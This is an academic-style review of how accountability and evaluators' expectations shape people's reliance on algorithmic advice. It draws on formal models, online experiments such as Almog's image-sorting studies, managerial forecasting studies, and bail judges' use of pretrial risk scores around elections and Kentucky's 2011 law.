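In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) tested several ways of giving advice in an online experiment where participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The best algorithm was designed on the assumption that people follow advice selectively, when they are uncertain. Participants who used it did better than unassisted participants and better than any algorithm alone. This supports designing advice around how people respond to it. But the experiment varied the algorithm, not the penalty for a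 failed override, so it can't show how large the extra loss is.

### When every override is costly

Beebe, the oncology nurse, doesn't quite fit the main model. She was sure the sepsis alert was wrong, and someone certain of being right expects no penalty for a failed override. But as she understood the rules, she needed a physician's approval, and asking for it takes time whether or not the nurse is right.

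McLaughlin and Spiess consider a variant in which the decision-maker always incurs a loss of d_safe when she overrides a safe recommendation. The highest risk she accepts after a safe recommendation is then (c_I − d_safe) / (c_I + c_II), or zero if that is negative. After a risky recommendation, it is (c_I + d_risky) / (c_I + c_II), capped at 1.

With costs of 1 and 4, a d_safe of 0.5 lowers the doctor's limit to 10 percent, just as a Δ_II of 5 did. Δ_II, the penalty for a failed override, has to be much larger to have the same effect because she incurs it only if she is wrong, which is unlikely. The two versions differ most for confident people. A doctor who is certain that her patient is healthy will skip the test however large Δ_II is, but she will order it once d_safe exceeds 1, the cost of a needless test.

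They also require different remedies. A promise not to punish honest mistakes would reduce Δ_II but not d_safe, which falls only if the hospital makes overrides easier.

### Sharing the blame

An extra loss can also come from what evaluators infer about a person's ability. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. This behavior, which economists call reputational herding, is inefficient for society but can be rational for managers who care about their reputations.

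In the model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Smart managers receive informative private signals about the investment, and dumb ones receive noise. Nobody knows who is smart, including the managers. Smart managers tend to receive the same signal, so when two managers disagree, evaluators suspect that at least one of them is dumb.

Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sets out a simple version in which success and failure are equally likely and two smart managers always receive the same signal. Suppose that half of all managers are smart and that a smart manager's signal is right 80 percent of the time. If evaluators believe that the second manager acts on her own signal, they will later put the chance that she is smart at:

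| Second manager's choice | Proves right | Proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager's | 65% | 46% |
| Opposite to the first manager's | 53% | 13% |

Being wrong alone would ruin the second manager's reputation, but being wrong along with the first manager would barely hurt it. When her signal contradicts the first manager's choice, the two cancel out, and either option is equally likely to be right. Acting on her own signal would give her an expected reputation of 33 percent, and copying would give her about 56 percent, so she copies. Evaluators can work out that she will copy, so they learn nothing from her choice, and her private information is lost.

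Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required smart managers' errors to be correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that correlation is necessary only in a special case of the model. If the investment looked more likely than not to succeed from the start, the second manager may copy the first even when their signals are independent. She expects the investment to succeed and wants to look like someone whose signal was right. People can therefore herd to protect their reputations even without shared blame.

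If a decision aid takes the first manager's place, a doctor has reason to agree with it whenever her evaluators think that good doctors and the aid see the same facts. Herding and recommendation dependence also differ in how a successful override affects reputation. In the table above, a manager who was right alone has a reputation of 53 percent, compared with 65 percent for one who was right along with the other manager. In McLaughlin and Spiess's main model, a successful override carries no penalty. Researchers could compare the two accounts by asking evaluators to rate doctors whose overrides turned out well.

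There is some evidence of reputational herding among stock analysts. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* compares award winners with runners-up of similar ability, and its overall results fit a model in which people with strong reputations herd less. A respected senior doctor may likewise find it safer to override an aid than a newcomer would. But the analysts were herding with other people, and evaluators may judge agreement with software differently.

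### When following the aid looks bad

Concern for reputation can also make people override an aid too often. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models a worker who makes a forecast with an algorithm's help. Her manager sees her forecast, the algorithm's forecast, and the result. The worker knows whether she is high-skilled (more accurate than the algorithm) or low-skilled (less accurate). Ideally, low-skilled workers would always report the algorithm's forecast and high-skilled workers would report their own. But then disagreeing with the algorithm would prove that a worker was high-skilled, so low-skilled workers would want to disagree too.

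Low-skilled workers therefore override the algorithm at least sometimes, even though they know it is more likely to be right. If such a worker is right 60 percent of the time and the algorithm 75 percent, the algorithm is right in two out of three disagreements. In some cases the workers' forecasts are less accurate than the algorithm's alone. As support, Weitzner cites a finding by Shaffer and colleagues that patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations, though employers may not share the patients' view.

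Weitzner's result differs from Scharfstein and Stein's because evaluators interpret disagreement differently. In his model, evaluators know that good workers are better than the algorithm, so disagreeing with it suggests skill. Scharfstein and Stein's evaluators expect good managers to agree with each other, so disagreement suggests that someone is incompetent.

The threshold formulas can produce the same reversal if we add a penalty for following bad advice, which McLaughlin and Spiess do not include. Let F be an extra loss the doctor bears if she orders a test on the aid's advice and it proves needless, perhaps because her head of department looks down on doctors who rely on software. When the aid recommends a test, she now skips it at any risk up to (c_I + F) / (c_I + c_II + F). With c_I = 1, c_II = 4, F = 1 and no penalty for failed overrides, this limit rises from 20 to 33 percent. She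 will override the aid and send home a patient at 25 percent risk, at an expected cost to society of 1.00, when a test would have cost 0.75.

If she faces both penalties, the limit is (c_I + F) / (c_I + c_II + F + Δ_II). With a Δ_II of 5 and an F of 1.25, the limit returns to 20 percent. Each mistake is then 2.25 times as bad for her as it is for society, so the two penalties together leave her decision unchanged. In this model, accountability distorts her choice only if reviewers punish one mistake out of proportion to the other.

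## Experiments in which an evaluator watches the use of advice

Researchers can test whether people adjust their decisions to suit an evaluator by telling some of them that an evaluator will be watching. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran early experiments like this with decision aids in simulated cockpits between 1996 and 2000. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Assigning accountability to professional pilots had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable for how they handled the automation were more likely to double-check it against other cues and made fewer errors. Burdick and colleagues also describe their result in terms of people who saw themselves as accountable. Feeling accountable may make pilots more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

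The students could easily guess what would please their audience. They knew which part of their performance they would be held accountable for, and someone who cares about accuracy will want them to check a fallible aid against reliable gauges. The researchers did not vary the experimenter's view of relying on the aid, so one can only infer what the students believed that view to be.

The experimenter's presence may also have mattered. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that in earlier studies the researcher stayed in the room and acted as an authority figure. He had 40 people play a simulation with an automated partner and no such figure. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in both players'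 scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Since the second group also thought the session didn't count, these differences may have had little to do with accountability. Wilkins did not tell either group how an interviewer would want them to treat the automation.

### An HR specialist who could see reliance on AI

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) gave people a stronger reason to care about their evaluator. In July 2025 he hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to sort blurred images for $10. He posted the half-hour job under the company name BuildingAI, which would invite 30 percent of the workers back to do the same work for $20. An HR specialist, also hired on Upwork, would score anonymous profiles of the workers to guide that choice.

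Each worker assigned each of 50 images to one of 16 categories, such as bear, boat or oven. An AI model then gave its own answer. If the two answers differed, the worker could keep hers or switch to the AI's. The instructions said, correctly, that the AI was right 85 percent of the time, and that it did well on some images people find hard but could miss some easy ones.

Almog randomly divided the workers into three groups of about 150. Workers in one group knew that the specialist would see only the percentage of their final answers that were correct. Workers in the other two groups knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. One of these two groups also read a reassuring message, but it made no difference to the results, so Almog combined the two groups.

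All the workers read that the specialist was instructed to judge who would be most accurate in another session of the same task with the same AI. Under those instructions, the specialist had no reason to care how anyone arrived at an answer. The workers still switched less often when the specialist could see them switch, as the first two columns of figures show. The other two columns come from a companion experiment, described below.

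| | Upwork, reliance hidden | Upwork, reliance visible | Companion, reliance hidden | Companion, reliance visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| First answers correct | 55.3% | 56.1% | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% | 80.9% | 78.2% |

Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer than the usual 21 on their first answer. The difference was only borderline significant, and their first answers were no more accurate. They also became no better at telling good advice from bad. Almog checked this by randomly cancelling 14 percent of the switches made by workers whose reliance was hidden. This reduced their average gain from having the AI from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3 points that the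 watched workers gained.

Without help, no worker was as accurate as the AI, but some did better than the AI after seeing its advice. When reliance was hidden, 24.7 percent of workers got more than 85 percent of the images right, compared with 18.5 percent when it was visible. The effects were similar for men and women, across ethnic groups and across levels of experience on the platform, and they lasted through all 50 images.

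Almog explains the result with a threshold like the ones in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Let p be a worker's confidence in her first answer and κ the AI's accuracy, which is 85 percent here. If she cares only about being right, she should switch to the AI's answer whenever p is below κ. If she expects the evaluator to mark her down for relying on the AI, she switches only when p is below κ − λ, where λ is the penalty for one switch, measured in correct answers. When p lies between the two thresholds, she keeps her answer even though she thinks the AI's is more likely to be right.

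The formula also covers an evaluator who rewards reliance. In that case λ is negative, the threshold rises above κ, and the worker gives up answers she thinks are better than the AI's. Accuracy falls here too. Almog did not test this case, because no group in his experiment had an evaluator known to like reliance on AI.

### What the workers were afraid of

After the last image, the workers could choose one of three sentences for the public feedback on their Upwork profile, which described them as putting in strong effort, highly skilled, or confident in their own judgment. Among workers who learned that the feedback would also show whether they had relied on AI more or less than average, 25.8 percent chose the sentence about confidence, compared with 11.9 percent of those whose reliance had been hidden. Almog concludes that workers feared that heavy use of AI would make them look unsure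 of their own judgment.

The wording of the exercise may have encouraged this choice. It reminded the watched workers that heavy reliance on AI might worry future employers, and it presented the sentence as a way to address that worry. Almog also asked 284 workers how important it was to signal each trait to employers. For work in general they put effort first and confidence last, but for work with AI they put confidence first. The question was neutral, but most of these workers came from the watched groups and had seen the same reminder. About 30 percent of the watched workers were worried enough to ask Almog to leave their reliance on AI out of the feedback, and he left it out for everyone.

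One watched group received the reassuring message that the specialist already knew all the candidates had a strong record on Upwork. Reliance fell by 4.6 percentage points in this group and by 4.0 points in the watched group without the message, although Almog had predicted that the message would partly restore reliance. In a questionnaire, workers often explained that the message had raised the specialist's expectations and that they had tried to meet them by using the AI less.

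Almog takes this as evidence that worries about image are hard to remove. But the message was about the workers' quality, not about what the specialist thought of people who rely on AI. If workers were trying to please someone they believed valued independence, praise for their record gave them no reason to stop. Telling them that the specialist didn't object to frequent switching would have tested this more directly, but Almog didn't try it.

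He asked 93 workers from the watched groups who had returned for a second job to take the specialist's place. Before starting that job, they scored 20 profiles of other returning workers from 0 to 100. Each profile showed only the worker's accuracy and reliance on AI. A high score made a worker more likely to become the evaluator's partner, and evaluators would earn 25 cents for every correct answer their partner gave in the second job, so they had a financial reason to care only about future accuracy.

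An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about 1 point, while an extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. Three more switches therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. When Almog analysed the evaluators individually, reliance had a statistically significant effect on the scores given by 70 of them, and 69 of those 70 gave lower scores for more reliance.

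If a worker expected the HR specialist to score profiles in the same way, λ in Almog's model would be 0.36, and the worker would switch to the AI's answer only if she was less than 49 percent sure of her own. An evaluator who scores this way could therefore give people a strong incentive to reject good advice, even while rewarding accuracy.

The penalty may be reasonable. If two workers both finish with 80 percent correct, the one who switched less often probably gave better first answers, so an evaluator might expect her to do better next time. Some evaluators may also have learned from the experiment itself that reliance looks bad, since they had done the first job knowing that someone would look at their own reliance and had read the reminder about worried employers.

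Almog varied whether the evaluator could see how much workers relied on AI, and he measured workers' attitudes to this reliance only afterwards. He did not tell workers what the evaluator thought of it. That they expected disapproval is therefore an inference, though a well-supported one. Showing the evaluator a worker's number of switches may itself have hinted that the number mattered, since workers could wonder why else it would be reported.

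### A watcher with no say over pay

*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) reports a companion experiment in which the evaluator had no influence over pay. Almog recruited 220 Americans through Prolific, an online study platform, to do the same task for $7, plus $5 if their final answer on one randomly chosen image was correct. At the end, everyone had to join a video call of a minute or two to learn whether they had won the bonus. Half also knew that the person on the call would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average.

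That person was Almog, and participants were unlikely to meet him again. He could not change their payment, and they didn't have to say anything to him. Yet those who expected the comparison switched less often, and their final accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points. Each extra time they rejected the AI's advice lowered their score by about 0.6 of a correct answer on average, which reduced their chance of winning the bonus.

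Before the call, 42 of the 110 people who expected the comparison said they felt uncomfortable, compared with 27 of the 110 who did not expect one. Those who expected the comparison were also less satisfied with their own decisions. Only 38 of them strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI, compared with 55 in the other group. Some of the people who expected the comparison seem to have known that they were turning down good advice.

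The drop in reliance came mainly from participants who were not white, while white participants showed no response. Almog suggests that some minorities may be more sensitive to being judged. But this was an exploratory analysis of a small sample, and there was no such difference between ethnic groups in the larger Upwork experiment.

This experiment barely meets the definition of accountability, because the watcher could give or take away only approval. Almog's instructions did not say whether switching often was good or bad, so we again have to infer what people thought he would like. The experiment does show that the effect does not require money.

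### Why less reliance can still be conformity

Reliance did not rise in both of Almog's experiments, as it should have if accountability made people defer to machines in general. The social contingency model predicts more overrides when people expect the audience to value independent judgment. The workers' fear of looking unsure and the penalties they imposed as evaluators suggest that they expected this.

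Almog's workers spent no more time on the AI's advice when someone was watching, and they rejected it almost indiscriminately. Conformity also explains this behavior better than more careful thinking does. People who prepare for every possible objection should examine the advice more closely and reject it mainly when it is wrong. If they only want to look independent, they have little need to be selective, because any override serves that purpose.

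Fewer switches also fit Weitzner's model, in which weak workers override an algorithm to look skilled. The reassuring message could have helped distinguish this reputation account from conformity, because workers whose skill is not in doubt should have less to prove. The message's failure counts somewhat against the reputation account. But many workers said the message had raised expectations, and if they believed this, they still had something to prove.

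Almog's evaluator also differs from the reviewer whom a nurse or doctor may fear. The HR specialist saw each worker's percentage of correct answers and percentage of switches, but could not look up an image on which a worker had rejected good advice and ask her why. A hospital reviewer can look up the one alert that a nurse wrongly ignored. Almog's experiments therefore show how people respond when heavy reliance looks bad overall, but reveal little about how they respond when they expect blame for a particular failed override.

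### When the audience seems to want objectivity

Accountability can also make people rely more on an algorithm. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked 410 online workers to estimate the value of a house as if they owned it. Some were deciding whether to sell it, which is an operating decision. The others had to report the value on a small-business loan application, where a lender would review it. After their first estimate, they all received a valuation 6 percent lower, either from a property website's algorithm or from an experienced estate agent. They could then revise their own figure.

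The researchers measured the weight people gave the advice, from 0 if they ignored it to 1 if they adopted it fully. When participants knew nothing about the adviser's accuracy, they gave the algorithm an average weight of 0.53 in the selling decision and 0.72 in the loan application. They gave the estate agent's advice roughly the same weight in both settings. A lender might welcome a lower valuation from any source, so if people had only been trying to look cautious, they should have moved further towards the agent's figure in the loan application as well.

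Aghazadeh and colleagues had not predicted this difference. They attribute it to people wanting to appear objective when they report a figure to an outsider, and seeing algorithms as less biased than human experts. They tested this explanation on another 101 people, who all had to fill in the loan application and could choose their adviser. When asked for an objective estimate, 54 percent chose the algorithm, compared with 37 percent when asked for an accurate one. The gap fell just short of statistical significance, but the difference was significant on a measure that also accounted for how strongly people preferred their choice.

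The extra reliance in the loan application nearly disappeared once participants learned that the adviser's valuations were accurate 90 percent of the time. They then gave the algorithm's valuation a weight of 0.65 in the selling decision and 0.70 in the loan application. The same information raised the weight they gave the estate agent's valuation in the loan application from 0.58 to 0.79. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people under scrutiny noticed that 90 percent accuracy still means some errors, and that they forgive errors less readily in an algorithm than in a person.

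Participants felt only slightly more pressure to justify themselves in the loan application, with average ratings of 3.82 versus 3.44 on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured this pressure but only inferred that lenders would prefer objective sources. They also asked how credible other people would find the advice, but they averaged the answers with participants' own opinions of it, so the results don't show how credible participants expected their audience to find it.

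Together with Almog's results, this experiment supports the view that the direction of the effect depends on the audience. Relying on an algorithm hurts a worker who wants to be hired again, because she has to show that her judgment is worth paying for, but it helps a loan applicant, who has to show that she hasn't inflated the value of her house. The two studies used different tasks and people, however, so the comparison is only suggestive.

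### Managers with an excuse to follow the advice

The experiment in *Managerial advice-taking*, by Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, came closest to making the advice the safe choice. The participants were 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, each with a budget and at least one employee to supervise. They decided how many walking frames a company should produce in the coming year. They received a sales forecast from either a marketing expert or an AI and could adjust it.

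If the final forecast missed actual sales by more than 10 percent, the company's board would question the manager's competence and expect a written justification of at least 200 characters. For some managers, this applied whether or not they changed the adviser's forecast. Others would not have to justify anything if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged, however wrong it turned out to be.

This rule closely resembles the extra loss in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, since a manager lost more from a bad forecast if she had departed from the advice. The researchers also made the advice bad on purpose, by producing the forecast with a method unsuitable for sales with a rising trend. They showed the managers how badly the method had done over the previous five years. A manager who wanted to be accurate, and to earn a slightly larger bonus, had good reason to change the forecast.

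| Adviser | Average adjustment, no excuse | Average adjustment, with excuse | Forecast error, no excuse | Forecast error, with excuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | 5.05% | 2.76% | 16.98% | 18.40% |
| AI | 5.18% | 5.99% | 16.96% | 16.97% |

With a human adviser, managers who had the excuse adjusted the forecast about half as much as managers who didn't. Their forecasts were somewhat worse, but the difference was not significant at the usual level. With an AI adviser, the excuse did not reduce adjustments. The managers considered the AI as competent as the human expert and trusted it about as much. When they had no excuse, they treated advice from both nearly the same way.

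Aschauer and colleagues argue that managers doubted whether their superiors would accept an AI as a scapegoat. Among managers who had the excuse, those who found the AI easier to interact with adjusted its forecast by 4.48 percent, compared with 6.85 percent for the rest. The researchers take this as support, since an AI that seems able to explain itself may be more useful to blame. But the managers had read that following the AI would excuse them, just as following the expert would. They also reported feeling less responsible when they had the excuse, whether their adviser was the AI or the expert. It is therefore unclear why they didn't use the excuse with the AI.

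This does not rule out that people sometimes defer to machines to protect themselves. The groups with an excuse had only 23 and 33 managers, and the difference between the expert and the AI was only borderline significant. The threat was also mild, since writing two or three sentences for an imaginary board is much less threatening than a lawsuit. The average adjustment is also an awkward measure here, because a manager who changed the forecast by 1 percent lost her excuse just as much as one who changed it by 10 percent. The share of managers who changed nothing would be more informative.

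Still, the experiment manipulated the protection from blame that many accounts of defensive deference only assume. Its rules made following the advice safe and departing from it risky. The board was given no opinion about the AI and wanted only an accurate forecast. Protection from blame was enough to make managers accept a forecast they had reason to distrust when it came from a human, but there is no sign that it was enough when the forecast came from an AI.

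Two earlier studies cited by Aschauer and colleagues suggest that people do sometimes turn to software when they have to justify themselves. In 2014, Stout and colleagues found that people who expected to justify their travel arrangements preferred to delegate them to an automated agent. In 2007, Fildes and Goodwin found that forecasters adjusted forecasts less often, and by smaller amounts, when they had to explain each adjustment in writing. The forecasters may have been trying mainly to avoid the extra work, rather than blame. They had to write an explanation even if the adjustment turned out well, much as Beebe needed a physician's approval to override an alert even if she was right to override it.

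### Pressure without an audience, and machines as reviewers

People who have to justify a decision usually also have something to lose if it goes wrong. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied the effect of having something to lose when nobody is judging. They cite Ashton (1990) as showing that the pressure of responsibility can influence decisions, and ask how pressure affects people who have an AI adviser.

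The 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people can do only slightly better than chance. They gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The researchers had selected the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them, but participants didn't know this. For one set of reviews, participants earned a 50-cent bonus for each correct decision. For a second set, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. For a third, they earned the bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

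The threat of losing money had mixed effects, which depended on whether the AI gave an explanation. When it gave none, participants under this threat were 6 percent less likely to keep a correct answer after the AI contradicted it. When ChatGPT supplied a written explanation, the drop was 8 percent, and participants also became 5 percent less likely to accept correct advice. Across all conditions, pressure had no clear effect on whether people accepted good advice, but it made them worse at resisting bad advice.

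This experiment had no evaluator, so it could not manipulate or measure an evaluator's preference. If Haduong and Smith are right, stakes alone can make people abandon correct answers when an AI disagrees. Researchers who compare accountable with unaccountable people could mistake this effect for a wish to please an audience. Haduong and Smith also cite a survey of managers by Gazit and colleagues, in which the pressure of responsibility seemed to override logical reasoning about when to use AI. The managers described their own behaviour, which the researchers did not observe.

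Busuioc and Alon-Barkat, in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, address a different problem, the selective use of advice. In an earlier survey experiment with Dutch participants, they found that people tended to follow an algorithm's advice when it matched their stereotypes. They designed a second experiment that repeats the first but tells some randomly chosen participants, before they decide, that they will be accountable. They hypothesize that this will make people less selective.

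The design varies whether participants have an audience, but what they think the audience wants has to be inferred. If they expect an official to dislike discrimination, they may reject advice that fits a stereotype because accepting it would look bad, without examining it any more carefully. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat would then see less selective behaviour for a different reason from the one they have in mind.

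Almog and colleagues studied professional tennis umpires, whose evaluator is a machine. Hawk-Eye, a system that tracks the ball, can overrule their calls in front of the crowd. Umpires make the call first and have no advice to follow, so the study can't show whether scrutiny increases deference. According to Almog's summary, public correction made one type of error worse for umpires relative to the other. He adds that machine review can improve their performance if one accounts for the psychological effects of public correction.

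This fits the idea that accountability distorts decisions when one mistake is more embarrassing than another. Hawk-Eye's verdict also makes clear which answer the audience will accept, unlike the HR specialist's opinion of AI. But the umpires did not know that verdict when they made the call, so they could only try to be right or choose the less embarrassing error. The study observed how they responded to review, but their beliefs about what the crowd or the players wanted are again an inference.

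### The experiment that is missing

Almog made reliance visible, and Aschauer and colleagues made following the advice safe, but none of these experiments told people that their evaluator wanted them to follow an AI's advice. That is the situation in which the social contingency model predicts more deference.

A field study by Grimon and Mills (2025), which Almog cites, comes a little closer. Child protection workers had to decide whether to send an investigator to a family that someone had reported. Their managers encouraged them to consult an AI tool in team meetings, and they received training on what they knew that the tool didn't. Working with the tool brought gains, and Almog suggests that the managers' support may have removed some of the stigma of using it. But encouraging people to consult a tool is different from wanting them to obey it. The workers also received the support and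 the training together, so the separate effect of the support is unknown.

A direct test could use Almog's image task and two real HR specialists, one known to prefer workers who follow the AI and the other known to prefer workers who trust their own judgment. Every worker would read about both specialists and about the AI's 85 percent accuracy, and a random draw would then decide which specialist scored her. Because all workers would have the same information, those scored by the first specialist would have no more reason to trust the AI's accuracy than those scored by the second. This would address the objection that a manager's support for a tool is itself evidence that the tool works.

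Two more groups would be useful. In one, workers would know that a specialist was going to see how much they relied on the AI, but they wouldn't know what the specialist preferred. In the other, the specialist would see only their accuracy. If workers follow the acceptability heuristic, they should switch more often than the accuracy-only group when their specialist likes the AI, and less often when their specialist likes independence. Accuracy should fall in both cases. For example, if the specialist who likes the AI values each switch at a tenth of a correct answer, Almog's formula puts the threshold at 95 percent. A worker who is 90 percent sure of her answer would then give it up for one she thinks is 85 percent likely to be right.

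Images that people usually get right and the AI gets wrong would be the most revealing, and Almog's set includes some. Before workers give their final answer, the researcher could also pay them for honest private estimates of how likely their own answer is to be correct. Workers would be showing defensive deference if they gave up answers that they privately rated as better than the AI's.

The experiment should also vary what the specialist can see. Some workers could face a specialist who sees only totals, as in Almog's study, and others a specialist who can open each image on which they rejected correct advice. If the second group relies more on the advice even when the specialist has no known preference, people fear blame for a failed override, regardless of what they think the specialist prefers. Almog's groups of about 150 workers were large enough to detect a change of four percentage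 points, so this experiment would need more groups, but not necessarily larger ones.

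## Bail judges, elections and risk scores

Two natural experiments in American bail courts come fairly close to randomly assigning judges to voters who like risk scores or voters who don't, which nobody has done. In one, some judges faced an election while their colleagues didn't. In the other, a state began giving judges recommendations in addition to the risk scores they already had. Both involved real decisions and a real audience of voters, reporters, legislators and crime victims.

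Soon after an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant can wait for trial at home. She can release him without payment, impose conditions such as a curfew, require him to post money, or keep him in jail. Under the law, she should choose the least restrictive option that will bring him back to court and protect the public, and she usually has only a few minutes to decide. A pretrial risk score predicts misconduct, here meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

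### How a score becomes a recommendation

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the score sheet that Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013, which has twelve yes-or-no questions. A defendant got 7 points for having another case pending, and 2 points each for a prior misdemeanour conviction, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and having no verified local address. A defendant with all four scored 13, the top of the moderate range of 6 to 13. One missed court date for a traffic violation would have added a point and made him high-risk. Judges heard only whether the risk was low, moderate or high.

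Someone has to choose the risk score at which judges should stop releasing people. Kentucky's legislators recommended release without money bail for everyone scoring below 14, which covered 90 percent of cases, although judges had been granting it in only 32 percent. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that a recommendation in line with the judges' existing habits would have covered only scores below 4. The predictions would have been the same with either cutoff, so the recommendation also reflects how much risk the legislators were willing to accept.

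### Why judges fear one mistake more than the other

People can see a judge's mistake when she releases a defendant who then commits a crime, but not when she jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, because he never gets the chance to prove it. McKay describes a Kentucky man, Keith White, whose bail a judge set at $7,500 in 2018. He couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial, so nothing that happened later could have shown that he would have been safe to release.

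Judges described this imbalance in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024), which drew on interviews with 27 judges in four large urban courts. One said a judge's worst nightmare was releasing someone on a lower bond who then hurt somebody. Judges in another court had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that might put them in the paper the next day. Esthappan found no similar public reckoning for judges who detained low-risk people.

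The judges used the scores selectively. One admitted he sometimes cited a score to justify a release that the victim opposed. When a score was politically awkward, judges would say they were ruling "despite" it and give their own moral assessment of the case. Esthappan concludes that judges took a political risk when they released someone against the score, but not when they were harsher than the score. These are the judges' own accounts, and Esthappan didn't measure how the scores affected their rulings. If the accounts are right, public pressure should make judges more willing to follow a recommendation to detain, but not a recommendation to release.

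### The months before an election

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who face competitive partisan elections. Their data cover 38,953 hearings before 55 judges between November 2016 and July 2019. Seventeen of the judges were up for re-election in 2017. For each quarter around the election, the economists compared the change in these judges' decisions with the change in the other 38 judges' decisions. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all the judges equally, such as a rise in crime. The two groups heard very similar cases. In both, the algorithm recommended detention for 20 percent of defendants, and the average defendant had just under ten prior arrests.

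Judges in this court released 67 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, compared with 88 percent of those it recommended releasing. Just before the election, the judges who were running became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly after the vote, and pretrial misconduct changed little.

The timing is the best evidence that the judges were responding to voters. A judge who had come to believe the algorithm was accurate would have had no reason to change her mind after the election. The pattern resembles Tetlock's temporary "elastic-band shifts".

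The result for misconduct is more surprising. People in jail can't miss court or commit crimes on the street, so more detention should have reduced misconduct even if the judges were bad at choosing whom to detain. The extra detention brought no obvious gain in safety, although a small reduction in misconduct would have been hard to detect with only 17 judges standing in one election. Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny does not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively.

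### Deference or harshness

Perhaps the judges weren't deferring to the algorithm. A judge who wants to look tough before an election will jail more people, probably starting with those who seem most dangerous. The algorithm recommends detaining many of the same people, so she would appear more compliant even if she never looked at its recommendations.

How judges treated defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing can help distinguish these explanations. Judges should have released more of these defendants if they had become more deferential in general, fewer if they had become harsher, and as many as before if they feared blame only for releasing someone against advice. In their summary, Angelova and colleagues report a change in compliance only for recommendations to detain, which is weak evidence against a general crackdown. Even an unchanged release rate among defendants recommended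 for release wouldn't rule out harshness, because most low-risk defendants are far from the borderline and a slightly tougher judge would still release them.

A more informative test would compare defendants just above and just below the cutoff for detention, who are almost equally risky. If judges are only being harsher, they should release fewer people on both sides of the cutoff, but if they are deferring to the algorithm, releases should fall mainly on the side where it recommends detention.

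Judges can also become harsher without deferring more. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined how judges' decisions changed after they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. The less skilled judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, against the algorithm's advice. The economists think these judges overreacted to a vivid event. Albright points out that fear of public scrutiny could also explain the pattern.

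Harshness may therefore explain some or all of the election result. Kentucky is a better test of deference. Its recommendations favoured release, so a judge who followed them more often can't simply have been getting tougher.

### Kentucky adds recommendations to its scores

In Kentucky, a court officer would phone a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail and describe the case. The officer could choose whether to mention the defendant's risk level until a law that took effect on June 8, 2011 made it compulsory. The scoring stayed the same. The law also recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for defendants at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for those at high risk. Judges could still set money bail if they gave a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

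Courts often introduce scores and recommendations together, which makes it hard to tell which one judges respond to. Kentucky's judges already had access to the scores before the new law. If judges use a recommendation only as information about a defendant's risk, the law should have made little difference.

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases, leaving out offences for which the same law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests. Lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose relative to high-risk defendants by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31 percent. But some of this rise may have come from making the risk level compulsory.

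Albright compares defendants near the cutoff between moderate and high risk to better isolate the effect of the recommendation. Someone with 13 points is almost as risky as someone with 14, but after June 2011 only defendants with 13 points came with a recommendation for lenient bail. Judges also heard "moderate" for a score of 13 and "high" for 14, and defendants with 14 points were more likely to have a prior felony conviction. Since both of these differences existed before the law, Albright subtracts the gap in lenient bail before the law from the gap after it. The table shows this calculation for both this cutoff and the one between low and moderate risk.

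| Cutoff | What the judge heard differently | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 to 14 points) | Risk level, plus a recommendation after the law | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate (5 to 6 points) | Risk level only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Judges granted lenient bail in 16 percent of cases with a risk score of 14, so an increase of 6.2 percentage points is a rise of about 40 percent.

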